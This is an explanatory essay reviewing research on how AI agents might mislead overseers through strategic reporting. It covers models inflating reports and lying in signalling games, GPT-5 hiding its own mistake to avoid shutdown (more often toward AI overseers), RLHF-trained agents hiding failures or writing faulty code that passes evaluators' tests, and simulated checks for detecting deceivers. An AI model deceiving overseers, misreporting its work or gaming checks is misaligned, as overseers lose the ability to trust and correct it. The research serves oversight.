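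The models adapted to descriptions of their opponents, choosing numbers close to zero against participants at game theory conferences and much higher numbers against first-year undergraduates. But they still overestimated how logically people in both groups would play, and often lost by playing "too smart". They also failed to identify the winning strategy in the two-player version, where the lower number always wins, so a player who chooses zero cannot lose.

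Several of the same researchers have since tried a different game in *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026). Players divided 100 campaign trips among nine states, and whoever made more trips to a state won it. More than 200 people and several popular language models submitted strategies, and every strategy played every other. People took all the top ten places in both tournaments that included AI, even when there were as many AI strategies as human ones. Players who reasoned more deeply than their opponents required had no clear advantage over those who used simple strategies.

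This task differed from the guessing game, and entries closed in November 2025, so the result doesn't establish how current models would do. The task also gave people an advantage they might not have over an agent at work. Players had to guess how a crowd would divide its trips without first seeing any of its choices, whereas an agent may have a long record of its manager's decisions.

Language models appear to overrate people by default, but training on human choices can correct this, at least for gambles. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model fine-tuned on the same collection of gambles predicted people's choices about as well as specialised machine-learning models.

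### Why a wrong estimate does not protect the overseer

One might hope that an agent with a poor understanding of people would be less dangerous, but the level-k formulas give little support for this. If the manager subtracts d from each report and the agent thinks the manager subtracts D, the agent reports S + b + D. The manager then chooses

A = S + b + (D − d).

When b = 1 and the manager believes every report, an agent that correctly estimates the manager's reasoning level misleads the manager by 1 point. An agent that expects the manager to subtract 1 point adds another to compensate, and misleads the manager by 2. Overestimating the manager's depth quadruples the manager's squared loss, from 1 to 4, and makes the agent miss its own target by 1 point.

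| Agent thinks the manager subtracts | Manager actually subtracts | Manager's error | Manager loses | Agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | +2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | +3 | 9 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The manager benefits only when the agent underestimates the discount, as in the last row. If the agent's estimates are too high as often as they are too low, with variance v, the manager's average loss is b² + v, compared with b² for an accurate agent. A scale's upper limit can reduce the damage, but it does so for any large exaggeration.

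The third premise must therefore hold for the agent to get what it wants, but the manager can be misled even if it is false. A manager who learns that an AI system tends to overrate people has no reason to feel safer, at least if the system also has a reason to inflate its reports.

### Learning what works without estimating levels

A system trained by reward may never need to estimate anyone's level explicitly. The models that Williams and Carroll trained on user feedback could target susceptible users just by detecting some cue in the conversation that correlated with good ratings. They didn't need to represent why some users were easier to influence than others.

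In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained senders on a wider range of readers. They turned criminal trials from London's Old Bailey into a game in which a prosecutor presents evidence over three rounds and the court updates its belief that the defendant is guilty. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, played the court. The prosecutor's reward was the increase in that belief, whether or not the defendant was guilty.

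The simulated courts all reasoned the same number of steps about the prosecutor but responded differently to evidence. If a court starts out 50 percent sure the defendant is guilty and hears evidence four times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if innocent, it should move to 80 percent under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. A conservative court that moves only half that far would stop at 65 percent. A court that overreacts by counting the evidence twice would reach 94 percent.

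Cheng and colleagues trained three small language models as prosecutors, once against courts that followed Bayes' rule and once against a mixture of types. They tested both versions on a mixture of simulated courts and on courts with behavior fitted to historical verdicts. The table shows the average increase in the court's belief, which could not exceed 0.5.

| Prosecutor | Mixed courts: trained on Bayesian | Mixed courts: trained on mixture | Fitted courts: trained on Bayesian | Fitted courts: trained on mixture |
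|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.406 | 0.455 | 0.257 | 0.440 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.397 | 0.443 | 0.204 | 0.344 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.445 | 0.456 | 0.419 | 0.390 |

Varied training improved persuasion by 2.5 to 12 percent on the mixed courts. Some gain is unsurprising, because those courts resembled the ones in the varied training. On the fitted courts, two of the models gained much more, while Mistral did worse than after training on Bayesian courts alone.

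The prosecutors may not have learned to recognise different kinds of court. In the case studies, they stressed causal links, anticipated counterarguments and handled weak evidence more carefully, all of which could work on many audiences. Varied training could therefore produce one approach that suits a mixed audience well, without any ability to classify individual readers.

Cheng and colleagues come closer to estimating how particular decision-makers think. They used 56,623 cases from 446 court sessions to estimate how strongly each session's judge weighed prior beliefs and new evidence. When given these estimates instead of a description in words, five of seven language models matched real verdicts more often, by 4.7 to 9.1 percentage points, while the other two did about 2 points worse. However, the estimates came from the same sessions as the test verdicts, so the improvement measures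 how well the method describes past decisions, not how well it would forecast new ones. Old Bailey juries also decided the verdicts, so each estimate describes a court session more than an individual's thinking.

### How much an agent could learn from a manager's record

A short record of a particular manager's responses may be more useful to an agent trying to learn how that manager reads its reports than a very large dataset about other people. If half of all managers believe reports and half subtract one point, and each manager's reliance also varies at random with a standard deviation of one point, data on a million managers would establish the even split very precisely. But an agent that knew only this would have a 50% chance of correctly guessing which group a new manager belonged to.

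If the agent could see, in points, how heavily the manager relied on each report, it could classify the manager correctly 69 percent of the time after one report and 94 percent of the time after ten. This calculation assumes that only two rules are possible and that the manager's rule stays the same.

Population data would still help where most managers read reports the same way. If 95 percent of them believed every report, an agent could treat everyone as a believer and rarely be wrong. Studies like Zhu and colleagues' suggest that AI can learn such frequencies well for tasks that resemble its data. The penny-matching program indicates that AI can also infer an individual's rule when it sees many of that person's responses in situations where the possible rules lead to different choices. Neither kind of data reliably predicts how a manager would read an unfamiliar kind of report.

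In many workplaces the agent would see much less than the manager's reliance in points, perhaps only whether the release went ahead. If the manager approves every release, the agent cannot tell from that record whether the manager is a believer, a discounter or someone who privately opened the log and found nothing wrong.

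## Whether AI systems behave like deeper senders

The argument's fourth premise is that an AI whose aim differs from its overseer's will exploit the overseer's rule for interpreting reports. An AI that has worked out this rule may still report honestly. Researchers have tested the premise in simple games where a language model plays the sender and has a reason to mislead.

### State plus bias

In the main experiment of *Truthful AI Advisors*, a model plays the sender in a cheap-talk game. The prompt gives it a state between 0 and 1 and a bias b, and it sends one short message without an explanation.

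The researchers tested eight models at five biases from 0 to 0.12, using the same 200 states each time. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The other four were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. One version of the prompt was neutral, another told the model to maximise its own payoff, and a third stated that accurate and honest communication was important. They collected 39,569 messages, including those from some later variations.

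The receiver was a statistical program that learned from other messages which state each message usually accompanied. The table shows how much of the information about the state the receiver could recover, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The averages exclude Llama because 16 percent of its messages broke the required format.

| Bias | Models conveyed | Most informative equilibrium | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
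| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 | 1.8 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 | 2.8 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 | 3.9 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 | 4.5 |

The models conveyed far more information than equilibrium allows, while usually overstating the state. Most messages were bare numbers, typically the state plus the bias. With a state of 0.30 and a bias of 0.12, a model would send 0.42. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of the numbers were within 0.002 of this sum. The fit was probably looser at larger biases. A sender that always added 0.12 would convey nearly all the information, so the figure of 0.815 suggests that some messages followed another rule or that the program misread them.

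Prompting the models for honesty instead of payoff made little difference to how much information they conveyed. That measure can't show whether they became more truthful, because a reader who knows a model's rule for choosing messages learns as much from 0.42 as from 0.30. But about a third of the messages at a bias of 0.01 answered the honesty prompt, so the 99.5 percent figure means that models inflated their numbers even when the prompt stressed honesty.

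The paper calls this pattern linear exaggeration and doesn't connect it with level-k reasoning, but an L1 sender also reports the state plus its bias. If the state is 0.30 and the bias is 0.12, the sender reports 0.42. A receiver who believes the report chooses 0.42, which is the sender's preferred choice but leaves the receiver with a squared error of 0.0144. A receiver who subtracts the bias chooses 0.30 and has no error, while the sender loses 0.0144, the same as if it had told the truth and been believed. The statistical program had learned to subtract the bias, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating.

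### Reasons to doubt the level-1 reading

The match with L1 could be a coincidence, because in this game the L1 message is the same number as the action the sender wants. A model that names its preferred action would also send 0.42. The payoff-maximising prompt encourages this by stating that the sender wants an action close to the state plus the bias. The honesty prompt gives the sender's payoff but not the receiver's, so a model might send 0.42 as an honest recommendation. A lie, in Sobel's sense, requires a message with an accepted meaning, and 0.42 alone could mean either "the state is 0.42" or "please choose 0.42".

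One more condition, which the benchmark doesn't include, would separate these explanations. If the prompt specified that the receiver always subtracts 0.12, a model that took the receiver into account would send 0.54, while one that named its preferred action would still send 0.42.

Some models could have used the subtler equilibrium strategy, in which the sender reveals only which of a few intervals contains the state. When the prompt gave the number of intervals, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84 to 99 percent of messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20 to 64 percent, and the four models without extended reasoning almost never did.

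The researchers then gave the models an interval count that no equilibrium could have. Gemini 3.5 Flash disregarded this number and stated a true equilibrium interval in 9 to 35 percent of messages, which suggests it had worked out the answer. No other model did so in more than 2 percent. GPT-5.5 may have calculated the equilibrium when given the right number, or it may have applied a familiar formula to whatever number it received.

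Using the equilibrium strategy would have increased the models' losses. Against a receiver that has learned to read the messages, a sender with a bias of 0.12 loses 0.0144 if it reveals everything and 0.0496 if it reveals only the interval. Giving models the number of intervals raised their losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Their transparency in the main experiment is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave if vagueness reduced their losses.

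The experiment also shows that a fixed rule for reading messages can fail. When GPT-5.5 began naming intervals, the receiving program read "Interval 7" as the number 7 and put it on the same scale as messages that gave a value between 0 and 1. The analysis therefore distinguished only two groups of messages, although GPT-5.5 had stated the exact seven-interval equilibrium. The researchers found the error by checking the messages directly.

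No person received these messages, and newer models have since appeared. The experiment shows that these models usually added an explicit bias to their answer when they were given one, but not that they expected anyone to believe them.

### Lying when it could help

In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) used a game in which a false message is easier to identify. A language model chooses option A or B, then writes to another player, who chooses next. In the basic version, the players have opposed interests, so the model gains by misleading the other player about its choice. The prompt doesn't suggest lying. A message counts as deceptive if it indicates the option the model didn't choose.

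The researchers ran eight models 144 times in each condition. The totals below add up the counts they report for each model.

| Condition | Deceptive messages in 1,152 runs | Share | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed interests | 217 | 19% | 0–49% |
| Shared interests | 172 | 15% | 0–42% |
| Nothing at stake | 64 | 6% | 1–22% |
| Opposed interests, other player has already chosen | 50 | 4% | 0–17% |
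| Opposed interests, with a reminder that lying is morally wrong | 108 | 9% | 0–40% |

The best evidence that models deceive strategically comes from changing the order of moves. Deceptive messages fell by 77 percent when the other player had already chosen and a lie could achieve nothing. But models misreported their choices almost as often when the players' interests were shared as when they were opposed. Misleading a partner with shared interests could leave both players worse off, so some of the false messages were probably mistakes.

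The rate of lying is weak evidence of depth of reasoning, because a true message could come from an honest sender or, as in Crawford's game, from an L2 sender that expects the other player to do the opposite of what the message indicates. Messages that indicated neither option didn't count as deceptive, so not all of the other 81 percent were true.

Taylor and Bergen report that models with better reasoning tended to deceive more, but the pattern has clear exceptions. Llama 3 70B deceived most often, in 49 percent of runs with opposed interests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Opus scored higher on a standard mathematics test but deceived in only 16 and 22 percent of those runs.

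The reminder that lying is wrong halved deception in one experiment, but stressing honesty barely changed the numbers in *Truthful AI Advisors*. This may be because saying "I chose A" after choosing B is plainly a lie, while a number like 0.42 can pass as a recommendation. The two experiments also used different models and wording, so the comparison is only suggestive.

All of Taylor and Bergen's models date from 2024 or earlier. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that newer frontier models also say one thing and do another, easily breaking public promises out of self-interest.

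### Human overseers and AI overseers

A small experiment with GPT-5 varied who read its report. GPT-5 played an AI team leader at a fictional company and had to report on a failure that its own mistake had contributed to. An honest account could lead the company to shut it down or reduce its role, and only GPT-5 could see the evidence of its mistake. In every version, the prompt made clear that the overseer would believe the report and act on it at once.

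| Overseer | Senior director | Deceptive reports |
|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 56% |
| AI | None | 94% |
| AI | AI | 90% |
| AI | Human | 58% |

GPT-5 deceived the AI overseer much more often than the human one. Adding a human director almost eliminated the difference, even though the director didn't read the report and had no part in the review. The pattern was similar in a second scenario, where GPT-5 could inflate its team's performance figures.

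In the basic level-k model, the sender's message depends on its bias and on the receiver's rule. Neither should have changed with the overseer, so the model predicts no difference. A penalty for lying in the sender's payoff, which leads to smaller lies, could explain the gap if the penalty was larger when the overseer was a person.

The kinds of deception fit this explanation. With a human overseer, every deceptive report left out the mistake or described the event as though it had happened automatically. With an AI overseer, about half went further, for example by inventing a review.

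This is weak evidence about AI in general, since it comes from one model and two related scenarios, both built so that honesty threatened the model's position. Newer models recognised the scenarios as tests too often to give usable results. Although GPT-5 deceived people less, it still deceived them in more than half of the runs with a human overseer.

### Training a sender to win agreement

These experiments used models that were already trained. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) instead trained a small sender, Llama 3.2 3B, to persuade. It argued for a claim on a controversial topic, and another language model gave its opinion of the claim on a seven-point scale. The sender's reward depended only on how far that opinion moved towards the claim, whether or not the claim was true.

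The training used one receiver, Llama 3.1 8B, but the benefits carried over to two others. The table gives the average shift in opinion over three rounds of argument.

| Receiver | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The sender evidently learned techniques that worked on more than one receiver. But the choice of receiver mattered far more than the training. The untrained sender moved Mistral over six times as far as it moved Llama.

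More capable senders were more persuasive, especially when they had several rounds to respond. DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama 3.1 8B by 0.23 points in one round and 1.27 points in three. The senders relied mainly on evidence, credibility and the likely impact of the claim, so persuasion did not necessarily involve lying. All the receivers were language models, and the 45 people in the study only judged whether one receiver had reacted reasonably.

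### How approval can reward exploitation

A sender can exploit a reader's blind spots without understanding the reader. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's outputs. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those judgements, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

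Suppose raters like reports that sound thorough but reject any that overstate the review by more than one point, because larger exaggerations are obvious. Reports that overstate it by one point will score highest, and training will make them more common. The agent ends up reporting S + 1, like an L1 sender with a bias of 1, although it may never have considered what the raters believed. Similarly, the models that Williams and Carroll trained on user feedback learned to treat susceptible users differently.

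In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this process mathematically for evaluators who see only part of what an AI does. In their example, an agent installs drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, software that lets programs use the card for computing. The evaluator sees only a log. The log always shows successful installations, but the agent can suppress the error messages from a failed one.

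If only the drivers appear in the log, the agent may have stopped after installing them, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed, and hidden the failure. Suppose the evaluator considers these equally likely. The drivers are worth 1 point to the evaluator. Installing CUDA adds 10, a failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more. The attempt has a 50% chance of success.

An openly reported failure leaves a total of −4. A hidden one leaves −5, but the evaluator sees a log that could mean either 1 or −5 and values it at −2. Hiding a failure therefore makes the run look two points better while actually making it one point worse. Averaged over successes and failures, the agent's options compare as follows:

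| What the agent does | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any failure | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any failure | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on the evaluator's judgements selects the last option. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. To define it, let G be the true value of a run and G_obs the value the evaluator expects after seeing the log. The evaluator overestimates the run by

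max(0, G_obs − G).

A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to another if it has both a higher average overestimate and a higher average G_obs. Hiding failures raises the average overestimate from 0 to 1.5 and average G_obs from 3.5 to 4.5.

This evaluator already suspects that half of such logs hide a failure, and so isn't credulous. In general, if the penalty for hiding a failure is r extra points, hiding looks better than open reporting as long as the evaluator's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r). Here r = 1, so open reporting looks better only if suspicion exceeds 83 percent. An evaluator who knew that the agent always tried CUDA and always hid failures would be certain that silence meant failure. Hiding would then appear to be worth its true value of only 3 points, less than open reporting.

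Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose CUDA has only a 10 percent chance of installing successfully, and the evaluator is 90 percent sure that silence about CUDA hides a failure. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1 point, but stopping looks worth −4.4 to the evaluator. Trying CUDA and logging the result is worth −2.5, and the evaluator sees it that way too. Training therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail, because the log shows that the agent isn't hiding a failure. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification.

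They also prove a more general result, which assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees and that training has unlimited comparisons to learn from. If the truly best policy doesn't look best to the evaluator, and training settles on one that looks best but isn't, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof doesn't require the agent to model the evaluator. The evaluator's assumptions about silence shape the ratings, which in turn shape the agent. But the analysis leaves out systems that report the results of their own work to people, so it applies to an agent's written report only by extension.

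### More convincing when wrong

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF could mislead real people. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators could look at the passage or run their own tests on the code, and they earned more for correct judgements.

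After training, people approved the outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. The last two columns show how often people accepted the model's answers to questions it got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
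| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programming task shows how training can fit outputs to what evaluators fail to check. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. After training, some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. The faulty programs also became harder to read, which left evaluators more dependent on testing. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled people much less often.

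A later examination of the code cast doubt on how far these results apply to normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that the training program had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model never received the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check whether the answer was right.

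Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three experiments with the full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and they found no sign that the model was gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. They didn't repeat the study with people or rerun the programming experiment, but they found that the training program had also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

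The correction weakens the claim that standard RLHF produced the effect, but it partly supports Lang and colleagues' explanation. A reward model that can't see the passage is an extreme case of an evaluator with a partial view, and giving it the passage led it to reward correct answers. But a partial view alone did not produce the effect. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but withheld the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose.

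Wen and colleagues found that human evaluators with limited time accepted more wrong answers from models trained to sound convincing. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

### As-if depth and represented depth

An agent trained on approval can write the same reports as an agent that reasons about its manager. The approval-trained agent has only as-if depth, because its behavior matches a level without depending on any model of the manager. The agent that reasons about its manager has represented depth, because it internally estimates how the manager reads reports and uses that estimate to choose what to say.

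The two agents behave differently when something changes. Suppose both have a bias of 1 and have worked only with managers who believe their reports, so both say S + 1.

| What changes | As-if depth | Represented depth |
|---|---|---|
| The new manager subtracts one point | Still says S + 1, and the manager is right | Says S + 2 once it learns of the discount, and misleads the manager by 1 |
| Nobody will act on the report | Still says S + 1 | Has no reason to exaggerate |
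| The report takes an unfamiliar form | Exaggerates only if the form resembles its training | Can work out a new way to exaggerate |

A manager can therefore correct an agent with as-if depth by subtracting the right amount, and the correction should keep working until the agent is retrained. If the developer uses managers' approval as feedback, the next round of training could teach the agent to say S + 2. The adaptation then happens through training, so its speed depends on how often the developer retrains the agent.

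As-if depth can be less safe for the overseer than real depth. An agent trained with managers who subtracted one point would report S + 2. If it then moved to a manager who believed every report, it would still report S + 2 and mislead that manager by two points. An agent that recognised the new manager's rule would report S + 1 and mislead them by one.

The experiments give mixed evidence about which kind of depth current systems have. Taylor and Bergen's models lied much less when the other player had already chosen, as represented depth predicts, but they still lied in 4 percent of runs. The models could also have learned from human writing that people have less reason to lie after a decision is made, and followed that pattern without considering the other player. Cheng and You's sender did well with unfamiliar receivers, but general skill at arguing would explain that even if the sender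 didn't model each receiver.

GPT-5's behavior clearly depended on whether the review involved a person. This shows that it responded to who its audience was, but not that it estimated how much that audience would discount the report, because the prompt said that every overseer would take the report at face value.

Looking inside a model could provide more direct evidence, but finding information about the reader there would not show that the model uses it. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, addressed a similar problem in two small models playing a repeated game. They identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguished cooperative messages from self-interested ones. Removing this pattern while the models chose their moves made them switch between moves more often, which showed that their choices depended on it.

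The equivalent for a coding agent would be to find where the model represents how much its manager discounts reports, then change that representation from "believes everything" to "subtracts one point" without changing the prompt. If the agent used the representation to exploit the manager, it would raise its reported score by one point. If the score stayed the same, the exaggeration would have to come from something else, such as a habit that earlier raters had rewarded.

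## Repeated dealings between a shallow overseer and a deeper AI

The release manager will read many reports from the same agent and build up a record of what it reported and how the releases turned out, which receivers in one-shot games don't have. The argument's fifth premise is that nothing in the setting corrects the overseer in time. That premise would fail if the manager could notice from the record that something was wrong, even without working out the agent's strategy.

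In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility with simulated players. ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph, and IPOMDP is the abbreviation for a standard mathematical model of agents that hold beliefs about one another.

### Nested models and their limit

In repeated play, a player's depth of mentalising (DoM) is the number of nested models of the other side that it can hold.

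- **DoM(−1)** players have no model of the other player and react to its moves as they would to the weather.
- **DoM(0)** players assume that they face a DoM(−1) player and use its moves to infer which kind it is.
- **DoM(1)** players assume that they face a DoM(0) player. They keep track of what that player believes and choose moves partly to change those beliefs.

DoM numbering starts one step lower than level-k numbering, so a DoM(0) player roughly corresponds to level 1. But unlike a receiver who always subtracts b, a DoM(0) player updates its beliefs after every move.

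A DoM(0) manager cannot represent a DoM(1) agent. The agent's plans depend on its model of the manager, so the manager would have to model the agent's model of the manager, which requires DoM(2). By the same reasoning, a player at DoM(k) cannot represent one at DoM(k + 1). More data doesn't help, because the player can only shift probability among the types it already considers possible.

This limit follows from the definition of depth, so it applies to any player whose depth is fixed. But people's depth may vary, since the same students reasoned to different levels in different games. A person can also suspect deception without knowing how it works, whereas the simulated DoM(0) player cannot consider the possibility.

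A manager can sometimes describe a deeper agent's behavior without representing its reasoning. An agent might report S + 2b because it has modelled the manager, but a DoM(0) manager could still add "reports run two points high" to its list of simple types and confirm it from the record. The manager's inability to represent the agent's reasoning matters most when the agent changes its reports in response to what the manager believes.

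### How a deeper sender passes as a harmless one

Alon and colleagues call a policy deceptive if it meets four conditions:

1. **It pays.** The deceiver expects to earn at least as much from it as from any other policy.
2. **It plants a false belief.** For some part of the game, the victim considers a wrong description of the deceiver at least as likely as the true one.
3. **The belief changes behavior.** The victim acts differently and does worse than if it had seen through the deception. The victim can't calculate this loss, so the researchers estimate it as the reward received minus the reward expected.
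4. **The victim is less deep.** The deceiver's DoM is higher than the victim's.

The last condition makes this definition narrower than Sobel's. It rules out deception between players of equal depth, although in ordinary life a liar can fool an equally clever person just by knowing more.

In the main simulation, a sender receives one unit of money in each of 12 rounds and offers the receiver a share, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The sender sends no messages, so the receiver can learn about the sender only from its offers.

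The DoM(0) receiver expects one of three simple senders. One makes offers at random. The other two start low and raise their offers after a refusal, but one insists on keeping at least 0.1 and the other at least 0.5. Against these two, the receiver gains by refusing low offers until the sender stops raising them. Refusing a random sender achieves nothing, so the receiver should accept whatever it offers.

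A DoM(1) sender exploits this by imitating the random type. It opens with a high offer, which the two bargaining types would almost never make. Suppose the receiver initially considers the three types equally likely, and that each bargaining type would open with 0.7 in one game in a thousand. The random type does so in one game in 11. After an opening offer of 0.7, the receiver is about 98 percent sure that the sender is random.

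The sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is equally likely to make any sequence of offers, so the receiver can never use low offers to rule one out, and it keeps accepting them. On average, the deeper sender kept 40 percent more than the receiver expected when the sender's minimum share was 0.1, and 70 percent more when it was 0.5.

A manager could make a similar mistake about an agent's reports. After several accurate ones, the manager may treat later errors as random and so see no reason to discount the next report.

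### Noticing without understanding

The deceived receiver has overlooked how little it has earned. A truly random sender offers half the money on average, so accepting every offer should earn about 6 units over 12 rounds. A receiver that has earned much less can conclude that the sender is not one of the types it knows, even if it can't tell what the sender is doing.

Alon and colleagues built this idea into two tests, which the receiver applies to every type on its list after each round:

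- **Behavior.** The receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers that this type might have made and checks whether the real sequence looks typical. One version measures how far a file-compression program can shrink each sequence, which reflects how repetitive it is.
- **Reward.** The receiver compares its total earnings with what it would have earned in simulated games against this type.

Each test has a cut-off, δ for behavior and ω for reward. With ω = 0.1, a type fails if the receiver's real earnings fall in the lowest or highest 10 percent of the simulated totals. Larger values make the tests stricter. (The paper sometimes describes a small ω as strict, but its algorithm works the other way.)

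If a type fails either test, the receiver permanently removes it from the list. When no types remain, the receiver stops relying on its beliefs and switches to a protective policy, which in this game means refusing every later offer. Refusing hurts both players, so a sender who foresees it has a reason to make better offers. A deceiver who knows the tests can adapt to them, but in the simulations doing so reduced its gains.

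The researchers tried five values of each cut-off, with 50 runs per combination according to the main text and 20 according to a figure caption. The table shows the receiver's average reward per round.

| Sender | Without the tests | With the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiver, minimum share 0.1 | 0.1 | Higher at most settings, about 0.2 at best |
| Deceiver, minimum share 0.5 | 0.1 | Higher only when both cut-offs are 0.1 |
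| Genuinely random | 0.5 | About 0.4 at lenient settings, less at strict ones |

The tests narrowed the income gap. With δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 percent. But at most settings, dealings with the more demanding deceiver soon broke down, and the receiver earned less than it would have by letting itself be deceived. The sender also lost heavily, which is why the threat deters it.

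The main drawback of the tests is false alarms. At the most lenient settings, they wrongly flagged a random sender in fewer than half of the games, but at the strictest they did so in almost all of them. Over 12 rounds, the total reward from a random sender averages 6 units with a standard deviation of about 1.1. With ω = 0.1, totals below about 4.6 or above 7.4 fail the reward test, so 20 percent of random senders would fail in the last round alone. With ω = 0.3, 60 percent would. Repeating the tests every round and never readmitting a type raises these rates further. Ignoring rewards that are too high, as the researchers suggest, would reduce false alarms.

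The receiver gains at most about 0.1 per round against the less demanding deceiver, and it loses about 0.1 against a random sender even with lenient settings. On these figures, the gains from testing make up for the losses only if such deceivers are at least as common as harmless senders, or if the threat of testing keeps deceivers away.

### What an overseer would need

The receiver in this game sees its own reward after every round, can refuse to deal, and can make a threat that the sender takes into account. An AI's overseer may lack any of these advantages.

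Rewards are the most obvious problem, because a defect in a payments service may surface months later or never. Suppose a serious defect occurs in 5 percent of releases when the agent reports honestly and in 15 percent when it inflates its reports. The manager reviews 40 releases and raises an alarm if too many defects have surfaced.

| Share of defects that surface | Alarm at | Honest agent triggers alarm | Inflating agent triggers alarm |
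|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 defects | 5% | 74% |
| One in five | 2 defects | 6% | 34% |
| None | – | 0% | 0% |

When only one defect in five surfaces, the manager will probably miss an agent that triples the defect rate. If none surface, the record looks equally good for both agents.

The behavior test doesn't need rewards. Alon and colleagues tried it in a second game that hid all payoffs until the end. Two players with opposed interests chose moves for 12 rounds, and only one could know which of two payoff tables applied. When a DoM(1) player knew the table, it opened with a misleading move that led a DoM(0) opponent to lose 4 points a round instead of breaking even. A DoM(2) opponent recognised the bluff and won 2 points a round. With the behavior test, the DoM(1) player noticed that this opponent didn't fit its model and switched to a safe move, after which both players earned zero.

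This is encouraging, but the behavior test protected the player who knew the table. An overseer is in the position of the other player, who has to infer the state from the informed player's actions. The simulations did not show that the test can protect an uninformed player who gets no feedback on rewards.

Refusal is also harder in practice than in the ultimatum game, where the sender loses its whole share for that round if the receiver refuses. A manager who refuses to rely on the agent may miss a deadline, while the agent may lose nothing that affects its behavior. An agent that models the manager's reactions might report more carefully if it expected a refusal. One manager's refusals would probably have little effect on an agent with only as-if depth, so the threat would have to reach its developer.

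The tests also need an accurate model of how harmless agents behave. A software update could make honest reports look unusual, and Alon and colleagues warn that ordinary errors in the receiver's model can set off the alarm. They suggest replacing the yes-or-no result with a measure of how well the behavior fits the model. A manager could then respond to a weak alarm by opening the log, so a false alarm would do much less harm than if the manager refused every later report.

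Even a perfect record offers limited protection against an agent that reports accurately until one important release. The researchers acknowledge that the receiver should also guard against this last-minute betrayal. They propose applying a similar test to language model output, but their simulations used only simple programs as players.

### What people notice over repeated rounds

People react strongly when they catch a lie. In *The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2021), senders and investors played 27 rounds. In each round, the sender looked at three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star, and reported a number of stars to the investor. The investor could keep 100 tokens or invest them. The computer then revealed one card, and an investment paid 300 tokens for a star and 30 for a blank. The sender earned 230 tokens if the investor invested and 30 otherwise.

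A blank card can expose a false claim of three stars, but a false claim of one or two stars can never be detected because either card is consistent with it.

When pairs stayed together, investors invested only 16 percent of the time after catching a lie, compared with 63 percent after an equally bad result with no detected lie. Investing without any information pays 165 tokens on average, so investors were willing to punish a liar at their own expense, as the protective policy requires. When partners changed every round, catching a lie made no significant difference to whether they invested with the next sender.

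But the threat of punishment mainly changed the kind of lies senders told. For senders who lied at least once, the table shows how often they told each lie when their cards allowed it.

| Lie | Chance of exposure | New partner each round | Same partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims three stars, has none | Certain | 27.9% | 1.4% |
| Claims three, has one | Two in three | 30.7% | 2.5% |
| Claims three, has two | One in three | 41.5% | 16.7% |
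| Claims one or two, has fewer | None | 52.1% | 46.7% |

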